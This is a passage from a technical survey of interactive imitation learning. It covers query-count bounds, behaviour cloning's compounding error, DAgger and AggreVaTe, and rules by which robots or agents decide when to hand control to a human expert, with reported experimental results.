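5. If the apprentice is right, the expert chooses a′ no more often than the apprentice's action. If a′ is better by (1 − γ)ε, the expert chooses it at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) times as often. The learner therefore expects different answers in the two cases, and the actual answer is evidence about which one is true.

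Working through the probabilities gives an expected information gain of at least

δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|)

per query. Over all possible apprentice policies, PAC-EIG makes |S||A|(|A| − 1) comparisons between actions, each with three possible results, so the initial uncertainty is at most log 3 times that number. Dividing the total by the minimum gain limits the expected number of queries to

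4 log 3 · |A|³(|A| − 1)⁴|S|² / ( δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² )

For 64 states, four actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the initial uncertainty is at most 844 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and each answer provides at least 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an upper bound of 2.4 × 10¹² queries, which would take an expert answering one per second about 75,000 years.

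On small gridworlds, the learner needed only tens of queries. On the 10×10 grid with five actions and β = 4, the visit-weighted version of PAC-EIG met the PAC condition after about 50 queries, while the formula for plain PAC-EIG gives 9 × 10¹². The theorem proves that the learner keeps making progress until it meets the condition, but the bound is useless for predicting how many queries that will take. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight.

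Most of the excess comes from how the proof works, not from the expert's errors. Even with a perfect expert (β → ∞), the formula gives 930 million queries for the 64-state example, where 64 answers would be enough. The proof assumes that the risk is spread as thinly as possible over states and actions, and it treats each answer as informative about only one comparison. Bajgar and colleagues suggest counting only the states that the apprentice can reach within about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which would help in large environments.

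Some of the extra answers that noise seems to require are really needed, however. If two actions differ in value by 0.01, the tolerance per state in this example, an expert with β = 2 chooses the better one only 50.5% of the time. A learner that took a majority vote would need about 16,000 answers to identify the better action with 90% confidence. If the expert erred this often in even one state, Melo and Lopes's bound for 500 candidates would also rise from 93 to about 740,000. In practice, the number of answers a learner needs probably depends more on how many near-ties it must resolve than on the number of states.

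Melo and Lopes had already proved a guarantee that allows for errors, but it required a finite list of candidates and error rates that the learner could bound. The proof for PAC-EIG holds for any prior over rewards and bounds regret directly. Its guarantee is relative to the learner's posterior, so the apprentice can still be wrong if the prior excludes the true reward or the assumed β is too high.

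The table compares the main bounds, including the one by Villin and colleagues for chosen environments. It mostly leaves out logarithmic factors and constants.

| Result | Learner chooses | Expert | Dynamics | Guarantee | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and Lopes | Any state | Errs at a bounded rate | Known | Finds the right one of N candidates | (1/λ) log(N/δ) answers |
| Komanduru and Honorio | Nothing | Perfect, policy given | Estimated | None: a lower bound | n log n transitions |
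| Metelli and colleagues (2021) | Any state and action | Optimal | Sampled on request | Reward works in a known target | \|S\|\|A\| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples |
| Lindner and colleagues | A route from a fixed start | Optimal | Unknown | Small value error at the start | H⁵R_max²\|S\|\|A\| / ε² samples |
| Bajgar and colleagues | Any state | Boltzmann, β known | Known | Regret below ε with probability 1 − δ | \|A\|⁷\|S\|² / (δβ²(1 − γ)²ε²) answers, for small ε |
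| Villin and colleagues | The environment | Boltzmann-like, η known | Known | Regret below ε in every available environment | d∗d_U / ε demonstrations, after a warm-up |

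## Letting the learner act and labelling the states it reaches

In the methods so far, the learner puts effort into finding a good question before asking it. It can instead attempt the task and ask about the states it reaches. This requires no posterior over rewards and no model of where actions lead, because running the policy produces the states.

### How one mistake can cost the rest of the task

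Ross and Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that behaviour cloning's worst-case loss grows quadratically with the length of the task, and the case for asking the expert about the learner's own states rests on this result. It applies to a task of T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and a clone that picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits.

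1. Until its first mistake, the clone stays in states that the expert visits. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε.
2. In the worst case the clone never recovers from it, and all the remaining T − t steps go wrong.
3. A first mistake at step t therefore adds at most ε(T − t) to the expected number of later steps lost.
4. Summing over the whole task gives ε[(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 0] = εT(T − 1)/2.

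The lecture notes *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025) use this form of the sum. For a 100-step task and a 1% error rate, it comes to 49.5 lost steps, about half the task. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the clone would get only one step wrong on average.

The sum slightly overstates the loss, because a clone can make its first mistake only once. Correcting for this lowers the figure to 36.6. With a smaller error rate, the correction hardly matters and the quadratic growth is easy to see. At an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives 5 lost steps in a 100-step task and 20 in a 200-step task.

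Ross and colleagues restate the theorem as J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε, where J is a policy's expected total cost and π_E is the expert's policy. They add that some problems do show quadratic growth. In one example from 2006, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. Their formula for this example matches a case where one error makes every later prediction wrong until a second error reverses the effect. With 100 items and a 1% error rate, the formula gives about 29 wrong predictions.

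More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a clone that learned to steer in a driving game and kept leaving the road, even with a very large training set. The demonstrations came from a driver who stayed near the middle of the road, so they contained almost nothing about getting back from the edge. The clone hadn't overfitted, since its error on held-out examples was close to its training error, and a linear predictor was adequate for the task, so the type of model wasn't the cause either.

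### Dataset Aggregation

If training data is plentiful and the task is short, the learner can train a separate policy for each step. It trains the first by ordinary cloning. It then runs that policy for one step, asks the expert what to do next, and trains the second policy on the answers. Each policy therefore trains on the distribution of states it will meet later. But a 100-step task needs 100 policies, and the learner can't stop early because it would have no policy for the remaining steps.

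DAgger trains one policy for all steps. Iteration i goes as follows.

1. Form the mixture π_i = β_i π_E + (1 − β_i) π̂_i, which takes the expert's action with probability β_i and the action of the learner's current policy π̂_i otherwise.
2. Run the mixture for one or more episodes and record every state it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states, whoever was in control at the time.
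4. Add these state-action pairs to the data from all earlier iterations.
5. Train the next policy, π̂_{i+1}, on the whole dataset by supervised learning.

After N iterations, the algorithm returns the policy that does best in validation.

Usually β₁ = 1, so the first iteration is plain behaviour cloning. After that, β can drop straight to zero or shrink gradually, for example by half at each iteration. The guarantee only requires the average β over iterations to approach zero. Early policies make many mistakes and may visit states that later policies never reach, and letting the expert choose some of the actions keeps the learner out of those states.

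Suppose the clone slips at B in the mud world and lands in the mud. The expert labels that cell "right", towards the goal, and the next policy is trained on that example. Keeping the old data stops the learner from forgetting what to do in A, B and C.

The mixture is often impractical with a human expert. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, explain that people may label a slowed-down video after the run, when they can no longer take over. They also found that people label such states inconsistently. An expert model can take over at any moment, and Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, use the mixture to train language-model agents.

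### The no-regret argument

DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, where "regret" has a different meaning from the one used so far. An online learner picks a policy in each round, then sees the loss for that round and picks again. The losses may change from round to round, and an adversary may even choose them. Regret is the gap between the learner's average loss and that of the best single policy in hindsight:

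regret_N = (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π̂_i) − min_π (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π)

A no-regret algorithm brings this gap to zero as the number of rounds N grows. Ross and colleagues treat each iteration of DAgger as one round. In the simplest version, without the mixture, ℓ_i(π) measures how often π disagrees with the expert in the states that π̂_i visits.

1. Retraining on all the data means choosing the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. This rule, called Follow-The-Leader, is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount.
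2. The average of ℓ_i(π̂_i) therefore approaches ε_N, the lowest loss that any single policy achieves on the pooled states.
3. ℓ_i(π̂_i) measures each policy in the states that it visits itself, which is the error that matters when the policy runs.
4. At least one policy does no worse than the average, so at least one disagrees with the expert at a rate close to ε_N in its own states.
5. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost, the wrong actions over T steps add at most uTε_N on average.

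After a number of iterations of order uT, leaving out logarithmic factors, some policy in the sequence satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε_N + O(1)

The bound grows linearly with the length of the task. With T = 100, ε_N = 1% and u = 2, its main term is 2, compared with up to 49.5 for the clone. Duisterhof and colleagues explain intuitively why training on old states is enough. Each new batch is a smaller share of the dataset, so the policy eventually stabilizes, and the states it visited before come to resemble those it visits now.

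The saving depends on u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a misstep in a flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge. The mud world has both kinds of misstep. If mud costs 4, stepping down from B adds 4 to the total cost. Stepping up from C into the jail adds 20, because even an expert can't get out. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), which analyses when covariate shift can be corrected, calls recoverability after a single step "often a very strong requirement".

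The policy class must also contain a policy that fits the labels. The comparison of 2 with 49.5 assumes the same error rate for both methods, but ε_N covers states that come after the learner's mistakes, and Laskey and colleagues point out that the right actions there may be complex and hard to learn. As Bagnell describes the guarantee, either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard or one of the policies imitates the expert well. A linear controller that can't represent the recovery manoeuvres may have a large ε_N, and the bound is then weak.

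Formal results exist for learners such as linear predictors and kernel machines, but not for neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. Bagnell reports that DAgger often works well with them anyway. The last policy also isn't guaranteed to be good, although he finds that it is usually sufficient in practice.

*Physical AI* cautions that the bounds rest on these assumptions and don't guarantee performance with finite data. Ross and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, which replaces ε_N with the best policy's loss on the collected data, but it needs on the order of T² log(1/δ) iterations. For 100 steps and 95% confidence, that is about 30,000 iterations, ignoring constants, while their experiments ran for 20.

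### Karts, Mario and handwriting

The first experiment used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A human expert supplied the steering, and the learner fitted a linear controller to screen images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each iteration added one lap, or about 1,000 labels.

Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more expert laps, because they were nearly all alike. Bagnell puts its failures at three to four per lap. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which randomly mixes old and new policies, still fell about twice per lap after 20 iterations. DAgger almost never fell after 5 iterations and never fell after 15.

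In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate future moves exactly. The learner received only features of the screen and its own recent history, and used four linear classifiers, one for each button. Each iteration added 5,000 labels. Mario had 60 seconds to cross a randomly generated stage about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

| Share of expert control | Average distance after 20 iterations |
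|---|---|
| First iteration only | 2,980 |
| Halved at each iteration | 3,030 |

DAgger covered about 70% of a stage on average. The clone did much worse and often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the clone had no examples of standing right next to one. Mario also got stuck under DAgger, but the expert then labelled those states. Ross and colleagues suggest that the gradual handover helped slightly because the expert's occasional moves freed Mario and led to more varied data.

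The handwriting task was to read about 6,600 words one character at a time, using each prediction to help predict the next character. A classifier that read each character on its own got 82% right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the learner's own previous guesses, reached 85.5%. The gain is small, but only 26 of the 154 inputs depended on the previous guess, so a wrong guess could have little effect on later predictions.

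These results are strong evidence that labelling the states the learner reaches can fix failures that more demonstrations don't. They are weaker evidence about how much human effort this takes, since a program supplied the labels for Mario and the handwriting labels came with the dataset. Bagnell also describes a later test in which a flying robot learned from a human pilot to steer between trees in a dense forest. It did almost as well as the pilot. Its crashes often happened when it dodged a tree, lost sight of it and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. Labelling more states would not have given the controller the memory it needed to avoid these crashes.

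### Learning what an action costs

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, show how this can go wrong for a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert always answers "straight on", which is easy to imitate, so a learner that drives off the cliff can still have few disagreements with the expert.

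Suppose the drive lasts 100 steps. One policy drives off the cliff at the first step and agrees with the expert from then on, so it disagrees once. Another stays on the road but steers slightly differently from the expert at five steps, harmlessly. DAgger's measure counts disagreements, so the first policy scores better than the second.

Ross and Bagnell's alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), has the learner predict the expert's cost-to-go, which is the total cost from a given action to the end of the episode if the expert acts from then on. To collect one example, it

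1. picks a time t at random
2. runs the learner's current policy up to that time (in the first iteration, the expert acts instead)
3. tries some action a in the state s that it has reached
4. lets the expert complete the episode, and records the cost-to-go Q.

The learner adds (s, t, a, Q) to its dataset and trains a policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go, Q. One way is to fit a regression that predicts Q for each action and choose the action with the lowest prediction. If driving towards the edge leaves even the expert unable to avoid a crash, the recorded cost is high, so training favours other actions.

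With a no-regret learner and in the limit of unlimited data, the cost of AggreVaTe's average policy is at most J(π_E) + Tε_class, where ε_class is the lowest average excess cost per step that any policy in the class achieves on the collected states. The bound has no factor u because it weights each mistake by its actual cost. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps and the best policy errs on 1% of them, with one error in 100 costing 50 and the rest 0.5. DAgger's bound allows an extra cost of 50 because it counts every error at 50, while AggreVaTe's allows about 1, since errors cost about 1 on average.

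AggreVaTe requires a lot of expert work for each training example. In a 100-step task, the expert takes an average of 49.5 actions to complete an episode, and the learner gets one example from them, while DAgger gets 100 from a single episode. Trying actions at random can also be dangerous on a real cliff road, although the expert may be able to estimate the cost without a trial. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe only to refine the result. They prove their claims but report no experiments. Li, Qiang and colleagues borrow the idea of having the learner start an episode and the expert finish it for language-model agents, but train on the expert's actions rather than on costs.

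AggreVaTe can also be too optimistic, because it scores each action by the expert's cost-to-go, which assumes the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so the cost-to-go is lower there. A learner that can't steer accurately enough will still choose the short road and eventually fall off, even if it could have driven the long one.

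### A label for every visited state

The main objection to plain DAgger is that it makes unnecessary queries. It has no acquisition function, so it requests a label in every state the learner visits, including those where the answer is already clear. In the mud world, a learner that walks S, A, B, C, G on 50 trips makes 200 queries about the same four cells. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* calls this strategy effective but "query-inefficient".

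With the same number of labels, DAgger still beat cloning in the kart game, so its labels were more useful on average. The full 20 laps took about 20,000 labels, which is more than an hour of continuous steering at five labels per second. The controller had almost stopped falling off the track after a quarter of that time.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, argue for counting the states the expert labels rather than whole trajectories, which also changes the theoretical comparison with cloning. Their variant of DAgger has the expert label one randomly chosen state per run and retrains after each label. This avoids collecting a hundred similar labels from one episode, but 1,000 labels require 1,000 runs, which is practical in a simulator but slow on a robot. The random choice also ignores what the learner has already learned, so some labels will still be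 redundant. In other methods, the learner decides during the run whether to request a label for its current state.

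## Deciding during a run when to stop and ask

To decide during a run whether to ask, a learner needs a rule it can apply at every step. The rule compares a measurement of the current state with a threshold to determine whether the learner continues or hands control to the expert. The main rules differ in what they measure and in how the expert returns control.

### Confidence and distance from known data

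*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) describes a learner that stops in states unlike any the expert has labelled and in states where the expert's labels for similar states conflict. Its policy is a classifier that returns an action and a confidence c. The learner also computes d, the distance from the current state to the nearest labelled one.

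Act if c > τ_conf and d < τ_dist. Otherwise pause and ask.

It needs both tests because a classifier can be confident far from its data. If the labelled states form a ring, for example, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle.

The distance threshold is three times the average distance between a labelled state and its nearest neighbour. To set the confidence threshold, the learner tests the classifier on labelled states held back from training and averages the classifier's confidence in its mistakes. If the classifier made three mistakes, with confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the learner would ask whenever confidence was 0.6 or lower, so it would still act without asking on a mistake like the third. The learner computes a separate threshold for each of the classifier's decision boundaries, because a single value tends to produce too many questions about some actions and too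 few about others.

Chernova and Veloso tested this on a simulated highway, where the car couldn't brake and had to weave between slower traffic. Every method started with the same 300 labels, which the totals below include.

| Who chose the states to label | Labels | Time in collision after training |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, guessing what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
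| Learner, separate thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Expert, only correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Learner's requests plus expert's corrections | 703 | 0% |

The learner needed far fewer labels when it chose the states itself, but only the methods with corrections eliminated the collisions. A learner that is confidently wrong doesn't ask, so someone has to notice the mistake. Using corrections alone needed about 150 fewer labels than combining them with the learner's own requests, but led to 278 collisions during training instead of 188. One of the two researchers provided all the labels, so the figures are weak evidence of how other teachers would do.

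Like the averaged entropy score, the rule handles ties between actions poorly. If the expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the learner keeps requesting demonstrations there. Chernova and Veloso later extended the method to recognise such states and treat both actions as valid.

### Predicting disagreement with the expert

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, a variant of DAgger. A second network, the safety policy, uses the camera image to predict whether the learner's action would differ from the expert's, without consulting the expert.

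Hand over if the safety policy predicts that ‖a_learner − a_expert‖² > τ. Otherwise carry on.

The safety policy trains on states where the expert's action is known. After each round, the learner adds the states the safety policy flagged, along with the expert's labels, to its dataset and retrains both networks.

Zhang and Cho used a car-racing simulator with seven training tracks and three test tracks. Steering ranged from −1 to 1 and τ was 0.0025, so a difference of more than 0.05 counted as unsafe. At first, about 22% of the training examples exceeded this threshold. Over three rounds, SafeDAgger added 70,000 labelled states. The DAgger baseline added the same number, picked at random from the states it had visited.

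After the third round, the SafeDAgger policy drove without errors on the test tracks and had improved much faster than the baseline. Both received the same number of labels, so this is good evidence that states with predicted disagreement are more useful to label than random ones. Even the initial clone drove perfectly if it could hand over control, which it did 7% of the time on an empty road and 11% in traffic.

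The expert in these tests was a program that, unlike a person, could take the wheel instantly and as often as needed. Zhang and Cho also trained a safety policy to predict disagreement one second ahead, which would give a driver some warning, and saw a similar trend.

### Separate rules for starting and ending a handover

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, count the cost of interrupting a person:

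burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of expert actions)

L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. If L is 10, ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches and take as long as 220 actions. With two takeovers of ten actions each, the total falls to 60, although the expert still performs 20 actions.

With a single threshold, control can flicker back and forth. LazyDAgger uses two, with β_R lower than β_H:

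- **Start** a handover if the predicted difference between the learner's action and the expert's is at least β_H.
- **End** it when the actual difference falls below β_R.

During a handover, the learner sees what the expert does, so it can measure the actual difference between their actions. Suppose it accurately predicts differences of 0.08, 0.11, 0.09, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.03 over six steps. With a single threshold of 0.10, the expert acts at the second and fourth steps, and control switches four times. With a threshold of β_H = 0.10 for handing over control and β_R = 0.04 for taking it back, the expert acts from the second step through the sixth. Control then switches only twice, but the expert acts five times instead of two.

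LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the expert's movements during training, so that the expert demonstrates recoveries from a wider range of states.

On three simulated walking and running robots, again with a program as the expert, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. It didn't always reduce the total burden, because it used more expert actions. On the second robot, the total burden was lower only if a switch counted as more than 4.3 actions, and on the third only if it counted as more than 7.6.

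In a test with a real robot and a human expert, the task was to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. Every method had ten attempts and used the same policy, which was cloned from 20 demonstrations and not trained further.

| Handover rule | Successes | Switches in total | Expert actions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0/10 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 2/10 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8/10 | 21 | 43 |

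Five of SafeDAgger's eight failures came from handovers that ended too soon. In these, the robot was making progress but ran out of its 15 permitted actions. In the other three, it failed to ask for help when its action was badly wrong. Both of LazyDAgger's failures also came from not asking for help, as expected, since the two methods start handovers by the same rule and differ only in how they end them.

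### Disagreement among several networks

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) measures how familiar a state is by training several networks on the same data. The networks propose similar actions near the training data and tend to diverge further away. Menda and colleagues call the variance of these actions the learner's doubt.

The learner acts if its doubt is at most χ and the squared distance between its average action and the expert's action is at most τ. Otherwise the expert acts.

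This rule is mainly meant to keep the system safe while it collects data. Checking the second condition requires an action from the expert at every step, even when the learner is in control. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline for fast-moving tasks, keeps this arrangement because it avoids waiting for a person to react. A learner meant to save the expert's time has to rely on the doubt condition alone.

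One of the two conditions can hold in a state where the other does not. Suppose five networks are steering a car on a road unlike any in their training data. They propose steering values of −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The average is 0, which means straight ahead, and the expert would also steer at 0.

| Rule | Measurement | Threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the expert | (0 − 0)² = 0 | 0.0025 | Learner drives |
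| Doubt | Variance = 0.18 | 0.02 | Expert drives |

When the ensemble's members disagree but their average action matches the expert's, the doubt rule is safer because it gives the expert control. The match is a coincidence, and the average could be far off at the next bend. EnsembleDAgger lets the learner drive only if the average is close to the expert's action and the members mostly agree, so the expert drives here.

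Menda and colleagues found many such coincidences when they trained a learner to balance a pendulum. The difference rule let the learner act in scattered, often dangerous states where its action happened to be right. Over 30 repetitions of six training rounds, the pendulum never reached a state from which the expert couldn't recover under the doubt rule. It did reach such states under the difference rule at both thresholds tested, though the stricter threshold reduced these failures while slowing learning.

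On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the doubt rule produced a better learner for the same loss in the combined performance of learner and expert. Using both rules was always safer than using either alone. Both experiments used programs as experts, and neither measured how much work the method would save a person.

The doubt rule treats familiar states as safe, on the assumption that a good expert keeps away from danger. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the expert has to pass close to danger to complete the task.

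### Leaving the decision to the person

In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), from Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), the person watches the learner, takes over whenever the situation looks unsafe, and keeps full control until they choose to give it back. The learner trains only on actions from these takeovers and the initial demonstrations. Kelly and colleagues argue that people give better labels when the system responds to them, whereas in DAgger a driver may be turning a wheel that has no effect.

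The task was to steer between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method began with 10,000 labels and gained at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger and behaviour cloning. Another test used a real car among simulated obstacles. The totals below cover the first 5,000 samples of test data.

| Method | Collisions | Times off the road |
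|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The reported rates imply that the clone and the DAgger policy each drove only about a kilometre. Kelly and colleagues say they have too little data for firm conclusions.

The takeovers also help with choosing the doubt threshold, a problem that Menda and colleagues left open. Kelly and colleagues recorded the learner's doubt each time the person took over and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values, since the later ones came from policies closest to the final one. In simulation, the trained car had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states below this threshold and 7.5 when it started in states above it. The person's judgement had therefore produced a useful threshold, but Kelly and colleagues used it only to assess the finished policy and left automatic handovers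 to future work.

HG-DAgger requires a person to watch constantly and react quickly. The person also has to judge when the learner is ready to continue, which means guessing what it will do next.

### Novelty, risk and a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, address the bottleneck problem by adding a measure of risk. A robot putting a ring over a peg has seen many demonstrations of this step, so its networks may agree, but a small error still ruins the attempt. The difference between the robot's action and the expert's isn't a reliable measure of this risk, because the same difference may be harmless while the gripper moves through empty space but cause a failure when it is closing on an object.

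ThriftyDAgger therefore learns to predict whether its current policy will reach the goal:

Risk(s,a) = 1 − Q_G(s,a)

Q_G is the discounted probability of success after taking action a in state s. The learner estimates it from its own attempts and the expert's takeovers. The target is 1 at the goal and γ times the estimate at the next state elsewhere.

- **Start** a handover if the networks' disagreement exceeds δ_h or the risk exceeds β_h.
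- **End** it when the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's actions is below δ_r and the risk is below β_r.

The user chooses a budget α, the share of time steps at which the learner should ask, instead of setting these thresholds directly. With α = 0.01, δ_h and β_h are the 99th percentiles of disagreement and risk over the states the learner has visited. The threshold β_r is the median risk, so the expert normally stays in control until the situation is safer than usual.

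Discounting makes the risk estimate depend on distance from the goal as well as the chance of failure. With γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal where success is certain has a risk of 0.63, while a state 10 steps away with an even chance of success has a risk of 0.55. Under this rule, the agent could therefore ask for help early in a long task that is going well.

Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on the ring-and-peg task in simulation, with a person controlling the robot from a keyboard. Each interactive method had 30 initial demonstrations and 10,000 steps of further training. The counts of takeovers and expert actions are averages over successful training episodes.

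| Method | Takeovers | Expert actions | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24/100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 19.8 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13.2 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20.3 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 1.0 | 7.8 | 49/100 | 18/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.8 | 35.1 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 43.6 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

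Hoque and colleagues conclude that ThriftyDAgger's takeovers are as informative as those a person chooses. But ThriftyDAgger's expert performed more than twice as many actions per episode as HG-DAgger's, so some of ThriftyDAgger's higher success rate may come from having more labels. In a later test, a surgical robot routed a cable around four pegs, and the two methods used similar numbers of expert actions (15.2 and 13.9). ThriftyDAgger then succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

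The budget limits how often handovers start but not how long they last, and in successful training episodes the expert performed 42% of all actions. Each of the two triggers also has its own 1% limit. The measured rates were 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk, so the total was nearly twice the nominal budget.

### Ten people and three robots

ThriftyDAgger's strongest evidence comes from a user study in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring-and-peg task, in sessions of 350 time steps. Between the robots' requests for help, they played a card-matching game, which stood in for other work that needs concentration. With HG-DAgger they didn't play, because they had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in.

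| Rule | Takeovers | Expert actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Mean idle time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with LazyDAgger, and people found 58% more pairs. The robots also completed more tasks than with HG-DAgger, even though people using HG-DAgger could give them their full attention. Participants reported less frustration and mental effort with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. Hoque and colleagues suggest that watching three robots at once was hard and that SafeDAgger's frequent interruptions were annoying.

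Ten participants is a small sample, but the differences are large and all in the same direction. The study supports letting robots ask for help when one person supervises several of them. It doesn't show that a robot times its requests better than a person watching a single robot times takeovers.

### Confident mistakes and outdated thresholds

All the learner-initiated rules depend on the learner detecting that it needs help, but several networks trained on the same demonstrations can share a mistake. Suppose five networks propose steering angles of 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11 where the expert would steer at 0.30. Their variance is 0.00004, far below a threshold of 0.02, so the doubt rule lets the learner drive. The squared difference between their mean and the expert's angle is 0.04, sixteen times SafeDAgger's threshold, but the learner can't measure it without asking the expert. Adding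 more networks might not help, since they could have the same gap in their training data.

A separate risk estimate can detect some of these cases, but it can also be wrong. On the ring-and-peg task, the version of ThriftyDAgger that used only risk succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts with help available. It requested help only once every three successful episodes, so it probably missed many of the states where it needed help.

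A fixed threshold can also become outdated as the policy learns, as *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) argues. The paper compares uncertainty estimates with the moments when people intervene in a driving simulator and finds that the two don't match well. Its alternative is to train the request rule to imitate people's decisions to intervene, which the learner then uses to decide when to ask for help.

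Some of the older methods partly adapt. Chernova and Veloso's learner recalculates its thresholds after new labels, and SafeDAgger retrains its safety policy each round. ThriftyDAgger's percentiles would keep the request rate steady if the learner kept updating them, but then even a nearly perfect robot would go on asking, because 1% of the states it visits will always lie above the 99th percentile.

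### When the expert changes

The expert's behaviour can change as well. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) studies a robot that wipes a whiteboard for a person who switches from straight strokes to a zig-zag. The whiteboard looks the same as before, and networks trained on straight strokes can all predict similar actions, so disagreement between their predictions may not reveal the change.

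The paper's method, ConformalDAgger, is based on conformal prediction, which puts a range around each prediction and uses observed errors to set its width. In the standard online version, the range has half-width q and should miss the expert's action at some chosen rate, say 10%. After each expert action, the learner updates q:

q ← q + η(miss − 0.1)

Here miss is 1 if the action fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and η sets the step size. With η = 1 cm, each miss widens q by 0.9 cm and each hit narrows it by 0.1 cm, so the width is stable when one action in ten falls outside.

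Suppose q is 2 cm and the robot asks for help when q exceeds 4 cm. If the expert switches to a zig-zag and three actions in a row fall outside the range, q rises to 4.7 cm and the robot asks. If the expert keeps to straight strokes, most actions fall inside the range and q stays small, so calibration also reduces needless handovers.

In the whiteboard experiment, ConformalDAgger made few requests while the person used straight strokes, even though the virtual-reality controls added noise to the movements. After the person switched to a new pattern, the uncertainty passed the threshold about halfway through an episode, and requested feedback rose to a total of about 35 time steps. LazyDAgger made similar requests but not in every episode, so it collected less data on the new pattern. EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger did not request the additional feedback they needed when the robot reached the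 whiteboard.

ConformalDAgger still needs some of the expert's actions before it can detect a change. It is designed to work when these actions come only occasionally, as they do in real use. But if nobody steps in while the robot is confident, it has no errors to show that its range is too narrow.

### Robots built on vision-language-action models

Since 2025, researchers have built similar rules for vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Many of these models produce an action as a series of tokens, each with a probability. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses a second network to predict whether the robot needs help from how the uncertainty of these tokens changes over time. The robot requests help based on this prediction, so its handovers are learner-initiated.

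This second network needs examples of when help was required. Detailed annotations gave the most reliable results, and coarser labels were a practical substitute when detailed ones weren't feasible. Conformal prediction was a useful baseline, but *INSIGHT* concludes that policies that generate actions token by token over a long task need methods designed for them. Extending the approach to diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually turning random noise into a movement, remains future work.

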